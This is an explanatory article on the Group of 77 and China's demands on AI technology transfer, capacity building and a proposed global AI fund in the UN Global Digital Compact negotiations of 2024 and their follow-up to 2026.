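# The Group of 77 and China's demands on AI in the UN Global Digital Compact

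## The Compact, the bloc and the negotiations of 2024

The Global Digital Compact (the Compact) is an agreement among UN member states on digital technology, including artificial intelligence. The General Assembly adopted it on 22 September 2024 in New York, at a meeting of world leaders called the Summit of the Future. It is the first of two annexes to the Pact for the Future, a longer declaration that covers development finance, peace and security, science, young people and UN reform. The other annex is a Declaration on Future Generations. In a policy brief for the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, Aishwarya Narayanan calls the Compact the first comprehensive multilateral agreement on digital cooperation and AI governance.

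The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* sets five objectives for states. They aim to close digital divides and speed up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030; widen inclusion in the digital economy; keep the digital space open, safe and respectful of human rights; make data governance fairer and more compatible across borders; and strengthen the international governance of AI. Most of the AI provisions come under the last objective, where governments promised to create two UN bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Compact does not cover military uses, because its preamble limits every commitment to "the non-military domain".

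The Compact is not legally binding. The United States put this on record at the UN General Assembly's *18th plenary meeting* (2024), on 7 October, when its delegate said that neither the Pact nor its annexes gave states new legal rights or duties or changed existing ones. Iran took the same view. Governments still spent months fighting over the wording, partly because diplomats treat the wording of an adopted UN text as "agreed language" and carry it into the next resolution, and partly because a request to the Secretary-General sets UN staff to work even if no court could enforce it. The first effect has been weaker than usual for the Compact. Narayanan reports that within months of its adoption, some states were already uneasy about repeating its phrases in other resolutions. States will review the whole agreement in the General Assembly session of 2027–28.

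### The Group and how it speaks

The Group of 77 and China (the Group) is the main negotiating bloc of developing countries at the UN. It was founded in 1964 and has kept the number in its name while growing to more than 130 members. *World leaders convene at summit of the future to address global crises*, in Uganda's Daily Monitor, puts the figure at 135. China supports the Group and negotiates alongside it but does not consider itself a member, so their joint statements are issued as "the Group of 77 and China".

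The bloc sets its positions at several levels. Heads of state set the broad lines at occasional South Summits, most recently in Kampala in January 2024, where they agreed on the Group of 77's *Third South Summit Outcome Document* (2024). Foreign ministers meet every year in New York and issue a declaration. Between those meetings, the country in the chair gathers the delegations, seeks a position they can all accept, and speaks for the bloc. Uganda held the chair in 2024, after Cuba.

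A bloc of this size agrees most easily on what its members want from richer countries, and much less on human rights, how far a state may control its own internet, or how to negotiate. During the talks, a "like-minded group" of sixteen countries worked alongside the Group, with Pakistan as its spokesman. It included China, Cuba, Egypt, Iran and Algeria, as well as Russia, which does not belong to the Group. These countries wanted states to negotiate the text line by line. South Africa, which belongs to the Group but not to the like-minded group, by contrast praised the negotiations as "intensive and transparent". Surasky (2024) reports clashes within the Group in *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found*, a blog analysis written during the talks, but does not say who clashed with whom.

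### From consultation to draft

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed a digital compact in 2021. According to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, the ambassadors of Rwanda and Sweden ran the first consultations in 2023. They took written contributions until the end of April and held "deep dives" on eight topics between March and June, one of them on AI and other emerging technologies. In September they summarized the consultations. Their remarks on AI dealt with risk and guardrails, and the call for more investment appeared under connectivity. The idea that poorer countries needed transfers of money and technology for AI was not yet part of the process.

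Zambia replaced Rwanda that October, and from then on the ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia drafted the text as co-facilitators. They published an outline in February 2024 and the first full text, the zero draft, on 1 April. Revisions followed on 15 May (Rev 1), 26 June (Rev 2), 11 July (Rev 3) and 28 August (Rev 4).

While delegates were arguing over Rev 2, a version of a report by the High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body) leaked. Guterres had appointed this group of experts in 2023 to recommend how the world should govern the technology. DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (2024), a newsletter from the registry for German internet addresses, dates the leak to 2 July. The final report came out in September 2024. The experts made seven recommendations, including a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a global fund for AI and an AI office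 in the UN Secretariat.

Delegations and blocs commented on each draft, and the co-facilitators then wrote the next one. States never negotiated the text sentence by sentence, which was the like-minded group's complaint. The method also left little public record for tracing a demand through the drafts. Readers can compare a bloc's statements with successive drafts to see what changed, but the co-facilitators did not publish their reasons for adding or cutting a phrase.

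Narayanan lists the old disputes between North and South that recurred in the talks: the right to development, technology transfer, intellectual property, cheaper finance for developing countries, and the "means of implementation", the UN's term for the money, technology and capacity building that let poorer states carry out what they sign. A newer dispute was over who should govern digital technology. Developing countries wanted governments and the UN at the centre, while developed countries wanted companies, engineers and civil society to share in governing it.

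### Silence, twice broken

By July the talks were behind schedule, and the co-facilitators tried to end them with a silence procedure. They circulated Rev 3 to all member states, and the text would be considered agreed if none objected by a set deadline. If a state objected, or "broke silence", only the passages it named would return to negotiation, as DNSRF's *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024) explains. The General Assembly adopted this procedure during the Covid-19 pandemic, when delegates could not easily meet. It is quick, but a single delegation can hold up a paragraph, and outsiders may never learn which one did or why.

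Accounts differ on the date of the deadline. DENIC's newsletter gives 17 July, while Surasky gives 16 July. ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), which dozens of campaign groups signed, also gives 16 July, at 3 p.m. New York time. 16 July is almost certainly right, since the brief gives the exact time and appeared only three days later.

Surasky names the European Union, the Group, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Australia among those who broke silence. DENIC counts more than ten objectors and adds Russia. Both sources describe the Group as objecting as a bloc, but both were outside the negotiations, and the co-facilitators did not release the letters of objection. They did not officially release Rev 3 either, and it became public through a leak.

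According to Surasky, three parts of the text went back to negotiation: internet governance, AI governance, and follow-up on the Compact. It is fairly well known that Western governments disliked the proposals for new UN institutions and processes, and wanted more support for the Internet Governance Forum, an existing UN meeting where governments, companies and civil society talk on equal terms. The Group's objections to Rev 3 never became public.

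One plausible guess is that the Group objected to Rev 3 because it weakened the provisions on funding. In Rev 2 of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), dated 26 June, the co-facilitators had written that closing digital divides "will require adequate, sufficient and predictable means of implementation". That sentence was new since Rev 1, and it is the kind the Group asks for. In Rev 3 the co-facilitators removed it and cut back a proposed fund for AI. But Surasky's list of reopened passages does not include the paragraph that lost the sentence, and the sentence never came back. The guess therefore explains the Group's motive better than it explains what the Group wrote.

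The co-facilitators tried again with Rev 4, putting it under silence until 3 p.m. on 29 August, barely a day after copies began to circulate outside the UN. This time Russia and individual members of the Group, including India, Eritrea and Iran, broke the silence, according to DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024). They objected mainly to the references to human rights and to the condemnation of internet shutdowns. Rev 4 had already gone some way to meet them on shutdowns. DNSRF points out that the co-facilitators had dropped the tests of necessity and proportionality and allowed restrictions "in accordance with national legislation". DENIC's account does not connect this second breach with AI or money.

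Talks continued into September, and at least one more text circulated, dated 6 September. In the final stage, developing countries made a gain in the Pact, if not in the Compact. Philémon Yang of Cameroon, the new President of the General Assembly, helped to secure a paragraph reaffirming "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle that richer states should carry more of the burden. China told the Assembly on 7 October that the principle now covered all areas of development, but the European Union said it applied strictly to climate action.

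### The adoption

Yang submitted the Pact and its annexes as a draft resolution on 20 September, two days before the summit. Russia responded by proposing an amendment that would add one paragraph to the UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024). In it, states would reaffirm that governments drive the UN's decisions and that the UN may not intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any State". The Secretary-General would report on whether UN bodies were respecting that rule and on how to avoid duplicated work. Belarus, North Korea, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria co-sponsored the amendment. *Summit of the Future Highlights* (Mwangi, Bullon-Cassis and Davenport, 2024) also lists Venezuela as a co-sponsor.

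The amendment was about sovereignty and contained nothing on AI, technology transfer or finance for developing countries. It would not have restored anything the Group had lost in the drafting. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Vershinin, nevertheless presented it as a defence of the global South against Western pressure, and complained that there had been "essentially no intergovernmental negotiations" on the Pact.

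The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, which meant setting it aside without a vote on its contents. Mexico and Cameroon supported the motion; Venezuela and Belarus spoke against it. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, according to the official record of the UN General Assembly's *3rd plenary meeting* (2024). Mwangi and her colleagues mistakenly describe this as a vote on the amendment itself and so reverse the sides. The Assembly then adopted the Pact and both annexes without a vote, as resolution 79/1.

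The Group split on the vote. Uganda, its chair, supported the motion, as did India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. Five of the seven votes against came from members of the Group: Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. China, Cuba, Pakistan, Algeria and Saudi Arabia abstained. China's foreign ministry nevertheless welcomed the Compact a day later, as the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024) reports, and spoke of the UN as the "main channel" for governing digital technology.

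States can still distance themselves from a text after it is adopted without a vote. Argentina, a member of the Group, went furthest and dissociated itself from the Pact and both annexes. Russia dissociated itself from parts of the Pact and the Compact, citing among other things the role of non-governmental organisations and of the UN human rights office. Iran listed ten provisions of the Compact that it could not accept, none of them in the chapter on AI. These statements have little legal effect because the texts were not legally binding.

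Uganda's prime minister, Robinah Nabbanja, gave the Group's own verdict the same day. In her *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2024) she regretted that the Pact fell short on the duty of developed countries to provide means of implementation, including capacity building, technology transfer and additional money. That passage concerns climate change, and the support she had in mind was for national climate plans, adaptation, and loss and damage. Her only point about AI was that states had agreed to start an "Annual Global Dialogue" on AI governance under the UN, which she counted as an achievement. States had agreed to a dialogue, but the co-facilitators had removed the word "annual" in Rev 3.

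## Technology transfer and AI capacity building

The Group asked for AI technology before drafting of the Compact began. On 25 May 2023, the diplomat Adiel Guevara Rodríguez of Cuba, which then chaired the Group, delivered the *Statement of the Group of 77 and China* (2023) at the consultation session on AI. He asked states to consider an "enhanced international technology framework" that would give developing countries preferential access to advanced technologies, help them build their own productive capacity, end "discriminatory restrictions" and promote research useful for the Sustainable Development Goals.

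The idea made little progress that year. The co-facilitators' issues paper on the 2023 discussions contained nothing on technology transfer, and on 12 February 2024 Godfrey Kwoba, Uganda's deputy ambassador, complained about the omission on the Group's behalf. He then set out a much fuller list of demands: transfer "on favorable terms for developing countries", an end to "technological monopoly", and the technology framework from the year before. The Group also wanted states to give up unilateral economic, financial and trade measures, which UN diplomats call "unilateral coercive measures". In practice, these are sanctions that the Security Council has not authorised.

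On 29 February Marvin Ikondere, also of Uganda's mission, said the Group wanted the chapter on AI to include capacity building, technology transfer, knowledge transfer and a leading role for the UN. He also asked that the follow-up to the Compact monitor whether developing countries were receiving the means of implementation.

None of these diplomats specified what transferring AI would involve. It could mean a licence to use a company's model, a copy of the model itself, the data to adapt it to a local language, the chips to run it on, or engineers who know how to adapt and run it. A country that gets only one of these may not be able to do much with it.

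### The case for transfer

Guevara Rodríguez made an economic argument, citing an estimate from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, that AI might contribute $13 trillion to $16 trillion to the world economy by 2030. Governments still recovering from the pandemic had to choose between investing in growth and paying for schools and hospitals, so most of them would buy AI late or not at all. Kwoba focused on power, describing technology transfer and capacity building as vital to the Group's goal that every country take an equal part in decisions on governing AI. A government without its own experts has to rely heavily on what others tell it when it negotiates over a technology they built.

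The Group makes its best argument in its 5 April response to the zero draft. The draft committed all states to a long list of targets for 2030, including basic digital skills for 80 percent of women and men, but did not make clear who was responsible for meeting them. The Group answered that developing countries would need support to carry out such commitments. If richer countries want poorer ones to sign up to the same targets, it seems fair to ask what the richer countries will contribute.

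Technology transfer is difficult because companies hold most of the technology, and governments cannot promise patents or trained models they do not own. Forcing companies to hand over their technology would also give them a reason to stay out of the countries that demanded it.

Governments can encourage technology transfer without confiscation, which the Group never asked for. They can pay for licences, publish the results of research they fund, or reward companies that share their technology. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property already requires developed countries to offer their companies incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries. On this reading, the main question raised by "favourable terms" is who pays the difference between the market price and what a poor country can afford.

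The Global Digital Justice Forum (2024), a civil-society coalition, went further than the Group, telling the co-facilitators on 21 May that AI transfer works only where intellectual property rules are flexible enough for domestic firms to absorb the technology. The Group did not mention intellectual property in its statements of 2023 and early 2024.

### "On mutually agreed terms"

In paragraph 17 of the United Nations' zero draft, the co-facilitators wrote that good laws and policies support "the voluntary transfer of digital technologies on mutually agreed terms to developing countries". "Voluntary" means that nobody has to transfer anything, and "on mutually agreed terms" means that the owner must accept the conditions. On 5 April, the Group objected to the "excessive caveating" through these two phrases, which it called unacceptable and said went beyond the 2030 Agenda, the 2015 agreement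 that contains the Sustainable Development Goals.

The Group's complaint about the word "voluntary" was sound under the 2030 Agenda, but its complaint about mutual agreement was weaker. Neither Target 17.6 nor Target 17.7 of the Goals contains the word "voluntary". However, Target 17.6 calls for more knowledge sharing "on mutually agreed terms", so the co-facilitators did not invent that phrase. Target 17.7 calls for the transfer of environmentally sound technologies "on favourable terms, including on concessional and preferential terms, as mutually agreed".

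The Group could have made a better argument from target 17.7, which combines the technology owner's consent with a promise of favourable terms. The co-facilitators had kept the consent but left out the promise. The target covers only environmental technology, however, so the Group would have been asking states to extend that combination to AI and other digital technologies.

The co-facilitators had also used the caveats less often than the Group's complaint suggests. Two of the three passages that mentioned technology transfer in the zero draft had no caveat. The table shows each passage alongside its counterpart, if any, in the adopted text.

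| Passage | Zero draft | Rev 1 and Rev 2 | Rev 3 and adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What access to digital technology includes | No qualifier | "On mutually agreed terms" | "On mutually agreed terms" |
| Laws and policies that support transfer | "Voluntary" and "on mutually agreed terms" | "On mutually agreed terms" | "On mutually agreed terms" |
| Commitment to promote transfer by 2030 | No qualifier | "On mutually agreed terms" | "On mutually agreed terms" |
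| Principle on means of implementation | Not in the text | Not in the text | "On mutually agreed terms" |

In Rev 1 of the Compact, the co-facilitators removed "voluntary" and applied the other qualifier, which requires the owner's agreement, throughout. Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* (2024) neutrally lists this as "consistent language". The change left the Group worse off because it added a condition to two passages that had none. Removing "voluntary" made little difference, since a transfer that needs the owner's agreement is already voluntary.

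The Group did not protest in public. On 16 May, a day after the draft came out, Ikondere praised the co-facilitators for including several of the Group's key points and said it would examine the text more closely.

The wording stayed the same in the United Nations' Rev 2. In *GDC Rev 3* (2024), the co-facilitators added a new principle, paragraph 8(l), which remained in the adopted Compact. In it, states promise to strengthen partnerships to "ensure the provision of the required means of implementation to developing countries", a phrase the South Centre (2025) highlights. These means include money, capacity building and, again, technology transfer on mutually agreed terms.

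Including means of implementation among the guiding principles was a gain for the Group, which had asked for them to run through the whole text. It also partly made up for the sentence on "adequate, sufficient and predictable" means that the co-facilitators cut in the same draft. But states promised to enhance partnerships, which is a much weaker commitment than promising to provide the means themselves.

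The Compact does not include favourable terms for technology transfer, although a draft of its parent document, the Pact for the Future, did. *Pact for the Future Rev.4* (2024), a review of the Pact's chapter on science and technology, reports that the fourth revision took up the wording of target 17.7, including "concessional and preferential terms", where the previous revision had only "on mutually agreed terms". As in the target itself, the change applied only to environmentally sound technologies, so it did not cover AI.

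The argument over "voluntary" continued in 2025, when states reviewed the World Summit on the Information Society, the UN process on digital development that began in 2003. The European Union's comments on a draft for that review contain the phrase "voluntary transfer on mutually agreed terms", though it is unclear who first added "voluntary".

### Who resisted

The United States came closest to objecting publicly. At the 5 April meeting, its delegate asked for "appropriate safeguards to respect intellectual property rights", saying that these promote innovation, according to the automatic transcript in Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024). The delegate did not mention technology transfer. Six weeks later, every passage on transfer included the qualifier. This fits the American concern, but other governments may have asked for the same thing in writing.

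Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024) notes that Rev 2 added a reference to intellectual property. The reference is in a paragraph on people's control over their data, far from the clauses on technology transfer.

The Group's concern about technological monopoly had unexpected support from the European Union, which asked at the same April meeting for stronger language on the risks of concentrated power in the digital economy, including the power of private companies. Rev 1 then added the principle that inclusion "requires tackling existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power", which remained in the Compact. The EU was presumably concerned with competition policy and the Group with access to technology. The wording is broad enough to cover both, and it does not commit anyone to a particular measure.

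The demand on sanctions was less successful. The Group raised it in both February statements and again in April, when it regretted that the zero draft had so little on the obstacles developing countries face, including sanctions. China raised the issue separately the same day. It wanted the Compact to call for a "fair, just, and non-discriminatory environment" in digital technology, which it took to include opposition to unilateral coercive measures. In Rev 1 the co-facilitators added a commitment to an "open, fair, inclusive and non-discriminatory digital environment for all" but did not mention sanctions. In Rev 2 they tied the commitment to small businesses, which should be able to "access and compete in the digital economy".

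The international technology framework, the most specific thing the Group asked for, left no trace in the successive drafts.

### Capacity building for AI

Capacity building was easier to agree on, since training people does not require a company to give up anything it owns. The European Union welcomed the zero draft's attention to capacity building, but said other initiatives and forums "may be better equipped" to help countries build AI capacity. It named the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly developed countries, as one of the bodies the Compact should build on.

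The zero draft contained a direct promise of "increased AI capacity-building" and also referred to sharing the benefits of AI. For computing power, data and talent, however, it mentioned only South-South cooperation, which is help among developing countries, and triangular cooperation, in which a richer country or an international organisation supports that help. The Group had already argued on 29 February that such cooperation was complementary and that North-South partnerships mattered too. In Rev 1 the co-facilitators added "North-South" both here and in the chapter on the digital economy, which is one of the clearer cases of the Group getting what it asked for.

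Rev 1 also introduced the broadest of the adopted provisions, now paragraph 55(c), in which states promise to help other countries, especially developing ones, to "access, develop, use and govern AI systems". A programme that teaches civil servants to use a foreign chatbot would cover only one of these four activities, while the word "develop" at least allows a country to ask for help in making its own models. However, the reference to sharing the benefits of AI was removed, and encouragement for international partnerships replaced the direct promise of more capacity building.

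Rev 1 referred to international cooperation to help developing countries develop "AI capacities". In Rev 2, the co-facilitators were more specific about what these countries lack, changing the phrase to "AI talent, data and compute capacities". Rev 3, issued fifteen days later, returned to "AI capacities", and paragraph 53 of the Compact kept that wording.

The Group lost the single plain statement of all three items, but the items remain in the agreement in looser clauses. In paragraph 60, states encourage partnerships on training programmes and on access to open AI models, open training data and computing power. In paragraph 61, they say they will use existing UN and other mechanisms to build skills and capacity in high-performance computing. In paragraph 62, they promote cooperation on high-quality data sets and "affordable compute resources". None of these clauses sets quantities or deadlines.

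The mention of open models may be more useful than the clauses on transfer. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download doesn't negotiate terms with each user, so the argument about mutual agreement hardly arises. Users still need hardware to run the model and people who can adapt it, which is why the paragraphs on computing and training matter. How to pay for computing and training was a separate dispute, over the proposed global fund.

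### Two resolutions in the General Assembly

During these talks, the General Assembly adopted two legally non-binding resolutions on AI, both without a vote. The United States led resolution 78/265, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, adopted on 21 March 2024. China led resolution 78/311, on international cooperation in AI capacity building, adopted on 1 July 2024.

The Group was wary of the American draft resolution. The co-facilitators had left the AI chapter of their February outline as a placeholder because of discussions elsewhere in the UN, and Ikondere insisted that a resolution still under negotiation should not pre-empt the Compact. After the Assembly adopted the resolution, the co-facilitators said they had drawn on it for the zero draft, and the US delegate urged them to build on that consensus.

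China's resolution focused on capacity building, and the United States supported it. China had made that easier by limiting the text to non-military uses and adopting the American phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The resolution also called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", similar to the language China had used against sanctions in the Compact talks. The United States could accept this wording without changing its policy because the text did not name export controls or any other measure.

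### What followed

The Group asked for monitoring, without which promises of capacity building are hard to check. The zero draft allowed for an annual report that might cover financial commitments and pledges. Rev 1 omitted this, and Rev 3 only invited states to report on their own contributions "on a voluntary basis".

China was the first to act on AI capacity building. According to Digital Watch's machine-written summary, it told the consultations in February 2024 that developing countries needed technology transfer, infrastructure, finance and training. In September, days after the Compact's adoption, its foreign minister, Wang Yi, announced an action plan on AI capacity building, which included a pledge to hold ten training courses and seminars by the end of 2025, mainly for developing countries. In December, China and Zambia set up a Group of Friends at the UN to promote AI capacity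 building. China ran workshops for foreign participants in Shanghai in September 2024 and in Beijing in May 2025. Training is the cheapest of the four things China listed in February, and it does not supply a country with chips or computing power.

In the same week as China's offer, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced a partnership with eight technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Together the companies promised more than $100 million for access to models and computing, for training, and for local data sets. This was close to what the Group had asked for, but the companies set the terms. Four months later a new administration took office, and in 2025 it closed USAID, the agency that had run much of American development aid.

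The UN Development Programme and Italy opened an AI Hub for Sustainable Development in Rome in June 2025. The hub works with African countries and companies on data, computing power and skills, so it matches the wording of Rev 2 better than a training course would. It is a start, but its success depends on how much computing power African users get through it.

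## The proposed global fund for AI

On 1 April 2024, the co-facilitators included an AI fund for poorer countries in the zero draft of the UN Compact. The fund was to launch in 2025 with a target of $100 million, financed by voluntary contributions. That spring, it was the only AI proposal in the Compact with a sum of money attached.

The idea of a fund does not seem to have come from the Group, whose diplomats had been asking for access to technology on better terms and for means of implementation in general. The Advisory Body also recommended a fund, but its report came out months after the zero draft. The office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy supported both the Advisory Body and the Compact talks, so the two proposals probably have a common source, though it is unclear who thought of the fund first.

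The Group's first response, a statement of 5 April 2024, called the zero draft's proposals on AI "a good basis", which covers the fund only by implication. The Group also wanted new mechanisms only where they would fill gaps. There seems to be no public record of the Group explicitly supporting the fund as a bloc in 2024. It is therefore hard to count the fund as one of the Group's own demands that year, although it would have met several of them.

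### Five versions of one clause

The co-facilitators rewrote the clause in every draft whose text became public up to July, and it changed again before the adoption.

| Text | What the Secretary-General was to do | Sum | Who was expected to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft (April) | Set up a fund | $100 million for launch in 2025 | Voluntary contributors |
| Rev 1 (May) | Set up a fund "under his authority" | $100 million at launch in 2025 | Public, private and philanthropic contributors |
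| Rev 2 (June) | Set up a fund and report on progress within 12 months | None | Public, private and philanthropic contributors |
| Rev 3 (July) | Develop "innovative financing options" | None | "Particularly" the private sector and philanthropy |
| Adopted text (September) | Develop "innovative voluntary financing options" that take account of the Advisory Body's fund | None | "Particularly" the private sector and philanthropy |

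In Rev 1 of the United Nations text, the fund would train people in AI skills together with technology companies and universities, support computing capacity, encourage the creation of good data sets, and promote uses of AI that serve the Sustainable Development Goals. In Rev 2, the co-facilitators dropped the $100 million figure and shortened the list. The fund would still "catalyze" AI capacity building and promote AI-based solutions for the Goals, but the clause no longer mentioned training, computing or data. The co-facilitators also added a deadline for the progress report.

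The co-facilitators dropped the fund in Rev 3 and made two other changes. States now "invite" the Secretary-General to act where they had earlier "requested" it, and in UN drafting an invitation leaves more room to do nothing. Rev 2 had encouraged "public and private investment", but Rev 3 singled out companies and philanthropists. The Group has always argued that developed countries' governments owe support to poorer countries, so this second change, which stayed in the adopted Compact, may have hurt the Group more than the loss of the fund's name.

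The adopted clause, which appears on the United Nations' *Objective 5.9* page, partly restores what had been cut. States again "request" the options, and they mention a Global Fund on AI, but only as a recommendation of the Advisory Body. That mention was added between Rev 3, dated 11 July, and the final text, which Yang submitted on 20 September. States had reopened the AI chapter in that period, so the timing is consistent with the guess that the Group objected to the cuts in funding, but does not prove it.

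The other additions suited the sceptics. The options had to be "voluntary" and "complementary to relevant United Nations funding mechanisms". "Voluntary" changed little for the Group, since Rev 1 had already relied on voluntary contributions. But the Group lost the instruction to create a fund. The adopted clause only required Guterres to write a report, and it did not oblige anyone to contribute money.

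### The European objection

The European Union (2024) made the clearest public case against the fund. On 1 July it told delegates that it "still" did not understand what the fund would add, and that the fund "would divert already scarce financial resources from existing instruments". The EU pointed out that it and its members already supported partner countries through aid, capacity building and investment, with a growing share going to digital infrastructure. It also said it could not support "centralized multilateral structures" that sidelined companies, engineers and civil society. This objection was about digital governance in general, but it could easily have applied to a fund under the Secretary-General's authority.

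The United States also called new funds premature. Ten days after the EU spoke, the fund was gone from the draft. The EU's objection was probably one reason, though other governments may have made the same complaint to the co-facilitators in writing.

The EU had a point that aid budgets are limited, and a ministry that pays into a new fund may well take the money from an old one. Guterres later conceded part of this in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which the Compact had requested. He warned of duplicated administration and competition between funds, and cited the fragmentation of climate finance as a recent example.

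The argument is weaker where it relies on existing instruments to pay for AI capacity in poor countries. The Advisory Body found no global fund with the size and mandate to do this. The UN's Joint SDG Fund, which has a section for digital projects, had limited expertise in AI, struggled to raise private money and did not always pay governments directly.

Recent funding announcements may also leave out many vulnerable countries. A summit on AI in Africa resolved in early 2025 to set up a $60 billion fund for the continent. Guterres calculated that even if this fund reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere would not necessarily benefit from any recent announcement. The UN's vulnerable group consists of 92 least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states. Guterres also noted that in several cases nobody had said clearly where the announced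 money would come from.

The EU and its members spend tens of billions of euros on aid each year, so a fund of $100 million from all donors together could not have diverted much of it. A donor might still reasonably worry that the UN would ask for more once the fund was set up, and less than two years later Guterres was asking for thirty times as much.

Some Europeans disagreed with the EU's position. *In the web*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, urges the EU to lead on a global AI fund and pay into it. It suggests redirecting money from the digital part of an existing EU programme. The EU had warned about this diversion, but the paper argues that it would be worthwhile because the fund would narrow the AI divide and help prevent a technological fragmentation that would weaken the EU's own influence.

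### What the fund would buy

Guterres published his report on 2 July 2025, and it is the fullest official description of the fund. He sorted countries into five tiers by their ability to use and build AI:

- **Tier 0** countries have unreliable electricity and internet connections, few experts, little usable data, and usually no national AI strategy.
- **Tier 1** countries have basic computing equipment in universities or government institutions and are trying out AI in fields such as health and farming.
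- **Tier 2** countries have mid-sized computing centres and some start-ups.
- **Tier 3** countries use AI widely in business and public services.
- **Tier 4** countries train large models of their own.

The fund would mainly help countries move from tier 0 to tier 1. It would pay for what Guterres called a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", which means enough skilled people, computing power, data and access to existing models to start experimenting, along with a national strategy and links to other countries. Much of the early money would probably go into planning. In 2024, 59 percent of UN member states and 84 percent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

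Guterres put the initial commitment at $1 billion to $3 billion, which would support a group of countries through this step over two to four years. The $100 million in the early drafts was the amount the fund needed to start operating, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Divided equally among the 92 vulnerable states, $100 million would give each about $1.1 million, which might cover some training and help with a strategy. The larger range would give each between $11 million and $33 million, which might also pay for some shared computing. Not all 92 would qualify at first, so the grants could be bigger.

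Even the larger sum would leave a country far from building its own advanced models. Guterres wanted the poorest countries to start by adapting models that others had trained, using a little local computing power supplemented by cloud services. This is sensible, because training a model from scratch is expensive and a country without reliable electricity has more urgent needs. But it only partly addresses the worry in the South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that developing countries will come to depend on foreign AI, some of it trained on their own data. A health ministry that adapts a foreign model to a local language gains some control over how it works, but still depends on the model's developer for new versions.

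Donors would have a large say in how the fund spent its money, because they would sit on its steering committee with UN bodies and representatives of the recipient countries. Independent experts would assess the projects. Guterres suggested that the fund close once it had met its goals. That might reassure governments that dislike permanent UN institutions, but it suits recipients less, because skills need constant updating and computers wear out.

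### Where the money would come from

The Compact had asked for "innovative" financing, and Guterres offered several ideas. In one, large technology platforms would donate between 0.01 and 0.05 percent of the value of relevant transactions. Raising $1 billion would take $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $10 trillion at the lower rate. Guterres did not name any platforms that had agreed to donate.

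As a precedent, Guterres cited a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. That is about $130 million a year, and at that rate the fund would take nearly eight years to reach $1 billion. Passengers have to pay the charge, whereas the platforms could stop donating at any time. Guterres acknowledged this difference but thought the model could inspire a voluntary version.

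He also proposed AI development bonds, modelled on the bonds that fund vaccines through Gavi, the vaccine alliance. Donor governments make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, the World Bank sells bonds against those pledges, and Gavi can spend the proceeds immediately. Such bonds make pledged money available sooner but don't add to it, so some government still has to make the pledge. They also suit vaccines better than computing equipment, because a vaccinated child stays protected for years, while a donor could still be paying for chips long after they were obsolete.

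Another option was a debt-for-AI swap, in which a creditor would cancel part of a country's debt if the country invested an equivalent amount in AI. This could help governments with heavy debts, but it would tie the savings to AI when a finance minister might prefer to hire teachers. The Group had pointed out in 2023 that governments recovering from the pandemic faced such choices.

According to the report, private investors rarely lend to or invest in the poorest countries because the returns are too low for the risk. Guterres therefore wanted voluntary contributions from governments and philanthropies to form the "backbone" of the fund. This differs from the Compact, in which states had sought money from the private sector and philanthropy in particular. For the countries that need the fund most, his findings are closer to the Group's older view that governments must pay.

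Companies could still help in kind, for instance with training or free computing time. Guterres proposed a mechanism to match such offers with countries' requests, and a platform where funders could coordinate their projects. Neither depends on the fund, which may be why these cheaper parts of the plan have moved faster.

### After the report

The United Nations marks the work as completed on its tracking page for the clause. The only milestone was Guterres's report, which he submitted. The clause set no deadline for the General Assembly to choose among the options.

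The Assembly returned to digital finance in December 2025, when it finished the review of the World Summit on the Information Society. The Group wanted stronger commitments on AI capacity building and technology transfer. According to Global Partners Digital (2025), a civil-society organisation, the EU and others preferred to keep the review technology-neutral and leave AI to the Compact, and the result largely followed their approach. States also invited the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, to form an internal task force on gaps in digital financing. Its recommendations are due in 2027, according to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*. The task force covers digital development as a whole, so it is at most an indirect response to the proposal for an AI fund.

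At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres publicly called for the fund's creation and set a target of $3 billion (UN News, 2026), the top of his earlier range. He described this as "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company", which is true only of companies with revenue above $300 billion. The South Asian Herald (2026) describes the call as "encouraged by the General Assembly". If that refers to the Compact, it is a generous reading, since states had asked for options without endorsing a fund.

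The Group then raised the fund by name on 8 April 2026, at consultations on the plan for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Uruguay's delegation, speaking for the Group, asked for more attention to financing. It noted that the Global Fund on AI "appears to be absent" from the plan and suggested covering it in the session on capacity building. The co-facilitators had included the proposal for the fund in the Compact's first draft two years earlier.

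In a submission that May, two civil-society organisations, CCG and GNI (2026), also called for the Dialogue to take the fund forward and prepare a roadmap for capacity building in individual countries.

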